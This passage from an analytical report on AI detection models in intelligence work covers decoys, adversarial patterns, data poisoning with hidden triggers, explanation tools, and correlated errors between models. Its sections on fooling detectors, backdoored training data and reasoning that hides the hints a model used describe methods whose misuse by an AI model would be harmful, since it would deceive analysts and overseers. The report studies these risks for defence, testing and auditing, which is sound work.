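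Best (1998) wrote more cautiously in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for the U.S. Congress, that the protest "may" have given India insight into American collection. The surprise had other causes besides concealment. The agencies examined the site regularly but not constantly, and the National Security Archive notes that satellite images could have given early warning if anyone had analysed them in time. A detection model might have helped by searching every image as it arrived. But a model trained on the 1995 preparations would have depended on the signs that India had learned to avoid.

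### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, pilots stayed above 10,000 feet for fear of Serbian air defences, and from that height decoys were hard to tell from real vehicles. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) recalls flying 28 missions in an A-10 attack aircraft and finding that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days. Serbian troops began moving at night or under cloud. They also hid their armour and drove between villages in seized civilian cars, so even a perfect tank detector would have missed those troops.

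It is still unclear how many decoys NATO hit. Its investigators examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, according to The Independent. They validated 93, attributed nine to decoys, identified 19 as duplicate reports and could not confirm the other 60. Decoys therefore accounted for between 5% and 38% of the reports, depending on how many of the unconfirmed strikes hit decoys.

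Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), whose author had been an Air Force consultant on the campaign, defends NATO's count and reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes on mobile targets of all kinds. A Serbian general admitted to losing only 13 tanks. Investigators who reached Kosovo within weeks could not settle the count, partly because the Serbs had already removed damaged vehicles. An agency could have the same trouble working out how often decoys had fooled its model.

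Pilots did not always mind hitting decoys. Haun explains that when targets were rare and bombs plentiful, wasting some bombs was better than letting real vehicles escape. The same reasoning favours a second look at every flagged launcher.

In Ukraine, wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, drew at least 10 Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks in 2022, an unnamed Ukrainian official told The Washington Post (Ukrinform, *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*). By the middle of that year, Russia claimed to have destroyed 44 HIMARS when Ukraine had received only 16. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* gives decoys as a likely explanation, though double counting and propaganda could also have inflated the claim.

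Russian claims about Patriot air defence systems have a similar problem. Russian officials said they had destroyed at least five by May 2025, and later that year claimed as many as five more. Ukraine had received seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots, according to Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, an article by two American air defence officers. Ukrainian teams stay near the decoys, move them about and tend them after a strike to make the site look in use. An analyst who checked a detection by looking for activity could therefore find it at a decoy.

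### The Marines and the cardboard box

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes another failure in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing a system to detect people. Its engineers spent six days improving it with the help of a team of Marines, according to Business Insider. The Marines then tried to avoid being detected.

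Eight Marines put a DARPA robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid inside a cardboard box and giggled as they approached, and another held branches and pretended to be a tree. The robot detected none of the eight, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* adds that they took just a day to work out how to defeat it.

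This is an anecdote about one prototype, and the published accounts give no error rates from before or after the disguises. Still, it shows that a larger test of the usual kind might have helped little. Thousands more images of people walking upright would have lengthened the system's record without showing how it responded to a moving box. A person watching the same camera would probably have found a box crossing a road suspicious.

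### Attacks in the laboratory and in the field

The Marines beat the detector with common sense. Much academic work studies a more elaborate method, the adversarial attack, in which someone uses the calculations of a neural network, or of a similar one, to design a change that will make the network err. These attacks work very well in laboratories but often work badly outside them.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether an enemy could use such attacks to hide a valuable vehicle from American sensors. They began with a simple model that classified 73% of small photographs correctly. When they knew everything about the model and could alter every pixel, they cut its accuracy to 8%. When they knew neither its design nor its training data, they built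 a substitute model, designed alterations that fooled the substitute, and used them to cut the original's accuracy to 18%. Keeping the design secret therefore gave the model little protection. But an enemy could alter the pixels only after breaking into the computers that carried the images.

The team then designed patterns to disrupt three models that detected vehicles from above. Adding the patterns digitally to the images cut detection almost to nothing. For an outdoor test, the team printed the patterns, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The printed patterns stopped working once the drone rose above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer capture their details. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an enemy might need a pattern the size of a football field for the attack to work from the distances at which military aircraft operate. The tests also favored the attacker,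 who had complete knowledge of the models.

One of their reassurances is weaker. They calculated that a model watching video at 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle about every 3.3 seconds, even if a pattern fooled it in 99% of frames. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, but a pattern that fools a model in one frame will very probably fool it in the next. A satellite that takes one photograph of the forest road provides no later frames.

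The study also found that simple ways of fooling a model could work better than sophisticated ones. A model that recognised speakers from recordings of Chinese speech was right 82% of the time. An adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and lower audio quality to 32%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide than an adversarial attack. This makes patterned stickers less of a worry, but an agency still has a problem if its model fails when someone throws a net over a launcher.

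The team left decoys for future work, so its finding that attacks are hard to carry out applies only to hiding. The wars in Kosovo and Ukraine suggest that decoys are much easier. Building a good decoy requires no knowledge of the network, since the decoy only has to look like the real thing.

Defenders can adapt as well. In one simulation, bright radar reflectors on vehicles cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56. But it is difficult to know when to retrain, because engineers can add a decoy that analysts recognise to the training data, but not a launcher that was missed.

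### Corrupted training data

An enemy with access to an agency's computers would have easier options than printing patterns. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that attacking the system around a model is often more practical than a mathematical attack when the attacker has such access. It lists the model, the specialised data, the software and the hardware among the weak points.

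Corrupting the training data is often called data poisoning. An enemy who could add or relabel training images might make a model less likely to flag one type of vehicle. A subtler attack would leave the model accurate except when a chosen mark appeared in the image. Such a model could pass every ordinary test, because none of the test images would contain the mark. Its good record would therefore not be evidence against tampering. If the enemy had also altered the test images, the record would be false.

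An agency can make this harder by recording where each training image came from and by taking its test images from a separate source. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving priority to protecting the training data and the model's weights.

Decoys can contaminate training data even if the adversary never breaks into the system. If analysts mistake them for launchers and engineers retrain the model on those labels, the next version will be more likely to label decoys as launchers.

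### Whether an explanation exposes a decoy

An analyst who learns why a model flagged a vehicle may notice that the reason is easy to fake. Suppose a tool shows that the flag on the forest road depended entirely on a long body and a cylinder on top. An adversary can build both from painted wood, so the analyst should look for something harder to imitate. Decoys often lack track marks, according to *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*. If the model had responded to deep ruts behind the vehicle, its flag would be stronger evidence that the vehicle was real.

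However, the analyst could look for ruts without an explanation. *False Targets, Real Survivability* opens with a Russian strike on what appears to be a Patriot radar. Military bloggers later study the video and notice wooden missiles, the wrong kind of generator and a man calmly driving a tow truck to the wreck. They identify the decoy from these details, and a model's reasons would have added little. Explanations would be more useful to an analyst with hundreds of flags and time to examine only a few closely, because they could show which flags rested on the outline alone. Engineers might also establish once that the model generally relies on outlines, then warn every analyst.

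An explanation may do harm when the target is a good decoy. If a wooden copy of a launcher has eight wheels and a canister, the tool will correctly report that the model responded to those features, which are relevant to identifying a real launcher. An analyst who had doubts about an unexplained label might lose them on seeing such sensible reasons.

Haun's attack on a barn in May 1999 shows how good reasons can support a false conclusion even when nobody is trying to deceive. He saw muddy tracks leading to the barn from earthworks of a kind Serbian tanks used. Intelligence had placed tanks in the area, and a drone had seen military vehicles enter a similar building the day before. He marked the barn with two bombs, and other aircraft followed. When he visited the farm 11 years later, the owner's son told him that tanks had made the tracks, but the troops had left the day before the strike.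 The bombs had destroyed a tractor, a car and 60 sheep. "None of these indications was wrong," Haun writes. An enemy who knew what persuaded him could have made the same tracks on purpose.

Explanations of a model's flags don't help analysts find a successfully hidden launcher, because a launcher the model misses produces no flag to explain. If India had avoided every sign a detector responded to while preparing its 1998 nuclear tests, an American analyst would have had no flag to question, even if the detector had been perfectly transparent.

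India's case is also the best argument for keeping reasons secret. Telling an analyst why a model flagged something does not reveal it to the enemy, but ministers and diplomats tend to share reasons more widely when they need to persuade someone. If Wisner had refused to show the images, India would still have known that the United States had detected its preparations, but it would have understood less clearly how.

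An adversary can also learn to fool a detector that no one can explain, because trial and error can show what works without showing why. The Marines could try a disguise and see at once whether the machine reacted. An army watched by satellite usually can't tell whether it has been detected, unless the detection leads to something it can see, such as a protest or a missile. Ukrainian crews learn that a decoy works when Russia attacks it. A model will therefore probably stay accurate longer if the agency uses its detections only for cueing than if every detection leads to a strike.

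An explanation of a detection should help an analyst with crude decoys, but much less with good ones. None of these cases compares analysts who had explanations with analysts who did not, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

### Testing by a hostile team

An agency can pay a team to find a model's weaknesses before an enemy does, by hiding launchers, building decoys and tampering with copies of the training data. National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the U.S. Air Force, recommends adding attacks on the AI component to ordinary cybersecurity testing. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to reproduce published attacks, physically or in simulation. They could not reproduce some of them and suspected that researchers had published only their best examples, so such testing can also show which threats an agency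 may safely ignore.

A red team mainly adds error rates for objects designed to fool the model. Suppose the team builds 20 wooden launchers and the model flags 18. An analyst who believes that decoys and real launchers are equally common in an area, and has ruled out everything else, can then estimate a chance of about 51% that a flagged object is real. The team should also report how much time, work and access each success took. A model that fails against a cardboard box within a day deserves less trust than one that fails only after months of work by people with a copy of its weights.

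If a model ignored all 60 of a test team's decoys, the rule of three would put its error rate below 5% with 95% confidence, but only for decoys like those. The enemy's engineers may build better ones. The team therefore needs time, freedom to try silly ideas, and members who know how the foreign army hides its equipment. It must also repeat the test as the enemy's habits change, which in Kosovo took days.

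The team should attack the whole process as well as the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) treats the design of the surrounding system as a defence. For example, a rule that someone must glance at the camera feed might have stopped the Marines. The same exercise could test whether explanations help, by giving them to half the analysts and comparing how many decoys each half accepts.

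Readers should learn the results too. For the vehicle on the forest road, the source description could add, "In an exercise this spring, the model flagged 18 of 20 wooden decoys." An analyst who read that would have to seriously consider that the vehicle might be a decoy, and would need evidence other than the flag to rule it out.

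## Whether explanations help people catch wrong detections

People demand explanations partly because they assume that knowing the reasons for a detection will help people reject more of the wrong ones. Researchers have tested this on doctors, factory workers and members of the public, usually by giving one group an AI system's answers and another group the same answers with explanations.

### The reasons a system can offer

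For an image, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the areas that most affected the score. On the forest road, it might colour the vehicle's wheels red. For data such as phone records, a tool can list the features that most affected the score, such as frequent travel. Models that generate text can write a rationale, such as "The vehicle has eight wheels and a canister."

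Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a heat map shows which parts of an image mattered but not how the model used them. If the map marks a vehicle's wheels in red, the model could have responded to their number, their spacing or the mud on them. They also distinguish between explanations that come from the decision process itself and "post-hoc rationalisation", which another program constructs by observing the system. A rationalisation may fit every decision anyone has checked without matching how the system works, and users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have.

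### Heat maps that ignore the model

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a simple test of whether a heat map depends on the model at all. They illustrated the idea with a model that has two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

If x₁ is a vehicle's length and x₂ is its number of wheels, the weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each input affects the score. An explanation of this model should therefore change when the weights change.

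Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from trained image networks before and after replacing the networks' weights with random numbers, either all at once or one layer at a time. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the outline of the object, so an analyst would see a highlighted launcher even if the network's weights were random.

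*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that draw boxes around objects, as the launcher model does. Passing the tests shows that a heat map depends on the model, but not that it helps anyone. Researchers seldom check whether explanations help people, according to a 2025 survey titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

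### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help people notice a faulty model. The researchers asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. Each clinician diagnosed two cases alone, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

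| AI support | Change from the clinicians' 73.0% accuracy alone |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The clinicians knew where pneumonia appears on an X-ray, so they could have used the maps to reject the prediction, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

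With the biased models, clinicians were 2.3 points more accurate when they saw heat maps than when they didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may have helped a little. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

### Factory workers and radiologists

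Heat maps helped workers at a Siemens electronics factory catch the AI's errors. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to check 200 product images each for defects, with an AI score for every image. Workers who also had heat maps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers who had only the score. They took no longer, at about five seconds an image.

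The team then asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in X-rays. Those with heat maps were more accurate overall but overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

| Radiologists' response | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct predictions | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 57.7% | 50.8% |

One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers had a reference picture of a faultless product. If the heat map marked a corner of a circuit board, they could compare that corner with the picture and see whether a component was missing. No such picture exists for a particular patient's lungs, or for a long dark shape partly hidden by trees.

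The radiologists' overall accuracy rose because the heat maps made them agree with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. But most flags for rare targets are wrong. If analysts responded to launcher flags as the radiologists did to predictions, heat maps would help them judge more flags correctly only if more than about 42% of the flags were correct. In the earlier example, where decoys left only 25% of flags correct, the share of flags that analysts judged correctly would fall from about 61% to 59%. Analysts who knew that most flags were false would probably be more sceptical than the radiologists, so these figures illustrate a risk and are not a forecast.

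### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference.

People's own skill mattered more than explanations did. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to overrule it. An analyst who can recognise launchers may therefore catch more errors than a novice with a heat map.

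A more recent review, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compared people who had AI advice and explanations with people who had only the advice. Across 27 articles and 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations, which means a typical person with explanations would do better than about 54% of those without them. The effect was 0.05 and indistinguishable from zero in the studies least prone to bias, and 0.28 in the most bias-prone. The effect of explanations that used heat maps or feature lists did not differ significantly from that of explanations that gave similar examples or described what would have changed the AI's answer.

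Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, offer some newer evidence in favour of explanations. They used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. But they compared different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, so they call this part of the analysis exploratory. Haag's comparison is better evidence about explanations themselves, although it covers only classification tasks.

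All three reviews measured overall performance, which can rise even when people catch fewer errors, as it did among the radiologists. Some experiments have looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), people shown wrong advice with a list of the features that influenced it did worse than people working alone, while those shown similar examples did not. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that wrong suggestions misled both tutors and lay people, with or without written reasons or highlighting. When the AI gave only a label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions it got wrong, and lay people on about 76%.

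*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports the opposite result. Its participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, and some saw its proposed path highlighted. Those participants could follow the path to see whether it ran into a wall, so, like the factory workers, they could check the explanation against something in front of them.

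### Written rationales

A written rationale seems easier to check than a heat map because its claims are in words. If a system writes that a vehicle has eight wheels, an analyst can count them, but even if the count is right, the wheels may have had nothing to do with how the system identified the vehicle.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Similarly, a model might identify a launcher in an image because the file name included "launcher", but cite the wheels in its explanation.

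*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another problem, the gap there can be between the reasoning a model writes before it answers and the answer it gives the user. An analyst who sees only the answer may miss an influence that the hidden reasoning mentions. The paper also cites a 2025 article by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues. According to that article's title, written reasoning "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". This is plausible for hard problems, which a model may need to write out steps to solve, but recognising a vehicle in a picture may not require any written steps.

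Even an accurate explanation can lead people to trust a machine's output too much. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations raised confidence in a language model's answers but didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Links to sources may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources helped people reject the wrong ones.

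In *Don't Be Fooled*, a study with 160 participants, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) found that people who received correct advice with incorrect explanations learned faulty ways of doing the task and carried them into later work without the AI. An analyst who was repeatedly told, wrongly, that launchers have a certain kind of cab might start looking for that cab.

### Evidence from intelligence analysts

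Experiments with intelligence analysts are much rarer. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 analysts employed by the American government. Each judged 40 pictures as real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute lesson on telltale signs such as malformed hands and inconsistent shadows, then judged 40 more. Accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts mistook fewer real photographs for fakes. Every analyst took the lesson, so practice on the first 40 pictures may account for some of the gain.

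The analysts had no detection model, so the experiment did not test explanations of a model's output. But it suggests that half an hour of learning what to look for can help analysts judge images themselves. An agency could similarly teach analysts which objects its launcher model confuses with launchers.

CREST warns that people are very good at inventing a story to fit any set of highlighted features, especially a story that suits what they already believed. It recommends letting analysts ask "what if" questions, such as how the output would change if a feature were different. But an analyst who expected a launcher could still ask only the questions likely to confirm that expectation.

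### What audits have found

The best evidence for explanation tools comes from audits, in which specialists examine a model before anyone relies on it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) audited the kind of model that other researchers had reported as highly accurate. The training X-rays of infected patients came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and those of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. The models did well on X-rays from the same sources that were held back from training, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

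The fall in performance revealed a problem but not its cause. Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, and the style of these letters differed between the two sources. To check whether the models relied on the letters, the team swapped them between images. This changed the models' estimates more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the patient's collarbones towards the top of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

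The audit found that some irrelevant cues, including the patient's position, were linked to COVID-19 in both collections. Testing at new hospitals could have missed this, because a model that relied on those cues would do well in Spain too, then fail wherever the link did not hold. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

Auditors can also find such cues without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness. If one of these networks can separate infected from uninfected patients, a model could do the same without learning anything about the disease. The check found sharpness and contrast cues in one popular collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three that medical professionals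 had assembled.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) audits military vehicle recognition, a task closer to the launcher model's. It used MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of ten vehicle types. A network trained and tested on whole images was right 99.1% of the time. Another, trained and tested on images with the vehicle blanked out, was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The fields around the vehicles differed enough for the second network to identify most of the vehicles.

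This shows that a network could have used the background, not that the 99.1% network did. A network that saw only the vehicles scored 98.5%, so they were also enough. A second experiment, with 40 types of civilian vehicle, gives stronger evidence of reliance on the background. Networks trained on two simple scenes reached these accuracies:

| What the network saw | Scenes used in training | New scenes |
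|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In new scenes, the networks did better without the background than with it, but even the vehicle-only network was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

Shaya also tested a model that its developers had first trained on about 180,000 radar images. On MSTAR it matched the ordinary network's 99.1%, but with the vehicles blanked out it scored 79.2%, about six points more than the ordinary network did. An agency choosing between the two by their test scores would not have seen this difference.

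Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to measure how much each part of a radar image contributes to a classifier's score (*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*). Suppose a launcher scores 0.10 with both vehicle and background hidden, 0.60 with only the vehicle visible, 0.50 with only the background visible and 0.99 with both visible. Revealing the background adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.39 if it comes second. The background's Shapley value is the average, 0.395, and the vehicle's is 0.495. Because the 0.99 depends so much on the background, it would be unreliable for a launcher on an unfamiliar road.

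### Explaining a detection and auditing a model

The clinicians and the COVID-19 auditors used the same kind of tool with very different results. A clinician saw one heat map at a time, while trying to diagnose a patient. The auditors were looking for faults in the model, and they could look through many maps for a pattern, then alter the images to find out whether the pattern mattered.

Auditors can test whether a heat map is misleading by altering the images. If the map highlights tyre tracks, they can erase the tracks from 100 images and see whether the network's detection scores fall. They must also erase patches of similar size elsewhere, because any unfamiliar gap in a picture may change the scores.

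An audit can show that a model often relies on tyre tracks, but not whether it did so for the vehicle on the forest road. Software could check each flag by blanking out the vehicle and running the model again. If the score stayed near 0.93, the software could send the flag to a specialist. This would partly protect the analyst against that fault without requiring them to interpret a heat map.

These results weaken the case for requiring analysts to explain every detection. Explanations help some people catch errors, particularly when they can check the reason against something they can see, but the average benefit is small, and a heat map may make a false detection more convincing. The results do not affect the argument from accountability, which is that an analyst may owe the reader reasons for a judgement even if having them would not have prevented a mistake.

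If a tested record is to be enough, it has to include more than accuracy on held-back images, and even a test in a new place can repeat the same misleading cues. The record should include tests with the vehicle removed, with the background removed and with suspicious details altered. These tests all measure performance, so someone who thinks a tested record is enough can accept them without requiring an explanation of any single detection. But auditors have to know which details to alter, and they can use heat maps to find candidates they would not have thought of.

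## Whether agreement between detections counts as corroboration

All three views rely on corroboration when a model's flag is not enough. A second model's flag on the same vehicle provides less corroboration the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

### What a second flag adds

The earlier detector had a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million images, it flagged 95 of the 100 launchers and 9,999 other images, so its precision was about 0.9%.

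A second detector with the same rates now examines the flagged images. If its errors are unrelated to the first detector's, it flags 95% of the 95 launchers and 1% of the 9,999 false alarms:

0.95 × 95 ≈ 90 launchers

0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100 false alarms

90 ÷ (90 + 100) ≈ 47%

Suppose instead that the second detector repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms. Its overall false alarm rate can still be 1%, so its own test report would look the same. But the result is very different:

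0.60 × 9,999 ≈ 5,999 false alarms

90 ÷ (90 + 5,999) ≈ 1.5%

An independent second flag multiplies the odds of a launcher by 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. The overlapping detector's flag multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6.

| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | Chance that an image flagged by both shows a launcher |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 47% |
| 5% | 15% |
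| 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0.9% |

Even a 5% overlap removes most of the benefit. Shared misses matter much less here. If the overlapping detector found all 95 launchers that the first found, the 1.5% would rise only to 1.6%.

Adding more detectors of the same kind does not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, shows that extra judges cannot add independent evidence without limit if their errors remain equally and positively correlated. When someone averages n votes that all have the same correlation r, a standard formula puts the equivalent number of independent votes at

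n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between the overlapping detectors' false alarms is about 0.6. Ten such detectors would be worth about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that above 1.7.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed on these questions about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

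Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed with each other more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. An agency that buys the two best models available may therefore get less independent evidence than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade other models overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. An agency that used one launcher model to check another's flags could overestimate their accuracy for the same reason.

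The 60% in this study and the 60% overlap in the launcher example measure different things. A launcher model can give only two answers, so two models that are both wrong about an image always agree. The analyst needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same image.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to this: the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one is wrong. Across four pairs of models answering difficult science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. The false alarms of the overlapping launcher detectors would score about 43%. If they scored 2.1%, the second detector would repeat about 4% of the first one's false alarms, and a double flag would be correct about 18% of the time.

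A large number of models can also agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all failed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. On one of these questions, all 37 chose the same wrong answer from nine possible ones.

### Object detectors

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured shared errors among models that draw boxes around objects, using images from a driving simulator that records where every object is. The results imply the following rates, which combine missed objects with false detections.

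| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | At least one wrong | Share of these errors that both made |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two versions of one design | 14.5% | 23.2% | 63% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, different designs | 9.6% | 27.5% | 35% |
| FCOS and SSD, different designs | 7.1% | 32.2% | 22% |

Different designs clearly helped. But if FCOS and SSD had made independent errors, both would have been wrong in at most about 4% of cases. Even this pair failed together nearly twice as often as that.

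The table does not show how many false alarms the detectors shared, which matters most for rare targets. Many of the shared errors may have been missed cars that were too small or too well hidden for any detector to find.

### Why models share errors

Common training data is one of the main reasons different networks make the same mistakes. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two image networks with the same architecture, trained on very different sets of pictures, shared fewer errors than two with different architectures trained on the same set. The paper suggests that any sufficiently flexible network will find the same misleading shortcuts in the same pictures. Two agencies that trained different networks on the same few photographs of launchers in the desert could both end up with models that respond to the sand instead of the launchers.

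Training two networks differently may not make their errors much more independent. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) found that networks trained without human labels made errors on the same images as networks trained with them. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), networks still made similar judgements when researchers changed the training labels or the part of the network that processes the image. Labels can nevertheless cause shared errors. If an analyst mistakes cranes for launchers and two teams train models on that analyst's labels, both models will tend to flag cranes as launchers.

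Developers also often build a specialised model by taking a large general one, called a base model, and training it further on their own images. Two launcher models from different suppliers may have the same base model and so share some of its weaknesses.

Two models with nothing else in common can still make the same mistake if they receive the same image. Both may mistake a shadow for a missile canister, for example. Changing the view slightly only partly solves this. When Nagao and Machida ran YOLOv8n on images from two cameras 30 centimetres apart, it was wrong on both images in 15.5% of cases. When they ran YOLOv8n and RT-DETR on a single view, both models were wrong in 9.6%. A satellite image of the forest road taken from another angle on another day would differ much more.

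The dependence is more direct when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose the launcher model flags the vehicle, and a second program that estimates military activity uses the flag to report "missile unit active". The analyst might take this as support for the detection, although the program would have reported nothing without the flag. Hughes and colleagues warn that errors in such chains can accumulate or interact in unforeseen ways.

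### The Niger uranium reports

Intelligence agencies had this problem with human sources long before they had it with models. Penkovsky's two codewords could make one agent look like two. Analysts thought that three other sources had corroborated Curveball. Analysts call it circular reporting when one claim reaches them by several routes and looks like several independent claims. A well-known case began in October 2001, when a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger planned to send several tons of uranium to Iraq.

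The same service sent a second report in February 2002, with what it said was the text of the agreement, and a third in March. A week after the second report, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued an article stating that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons a year. The article did not assess whether the report was credible.

The CIA then sent a former ambassador to Niger. A former prime minister told him that an Iraqi delegation had visited in 1999. The former prime minister said he had assumed it wanted uranium but had let the matter drop. According to *Niger Conclusions*, part of the U.S. Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report on prewar intelligence, most analysts thought this made the earlier reports more credible. State Department analysts thought it supported their view that Niger was unlikely to sell.

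More apparent support arrived that autumn. In its September dossier on Iraqi weapons, the British government said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. In November, a French official told American diplomats that France believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. That same month, the U.S. Navy reported that uranium for Iraq was in a warehouse in Benin.

| Apparent support | What it rested on |
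|---|---|
| Three reports from a foreign service | Forged documents |
| Defense Intelligence Agency article | The foreign service's second report |
| French statement | The same forged documents |
| Former ambassador's report | Conversations with former officials in Niger |
| U.S. Navy report | An allegation that named a businessman, whom the agencies never contacted |
| British dossier | Other intelligence, according to the Butler Review |

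An Italian journalist gave copies of the uranium documents to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. A State Department analyst noticed that an accompanying paper described an absurd military campaign that would have united Iraq with Iran, and that it had the same stamp as the uranium documents. Even after he had warned them, CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts did not examine the documents carefully enough to see the obvious problems, according to *Niger Conclusions*.

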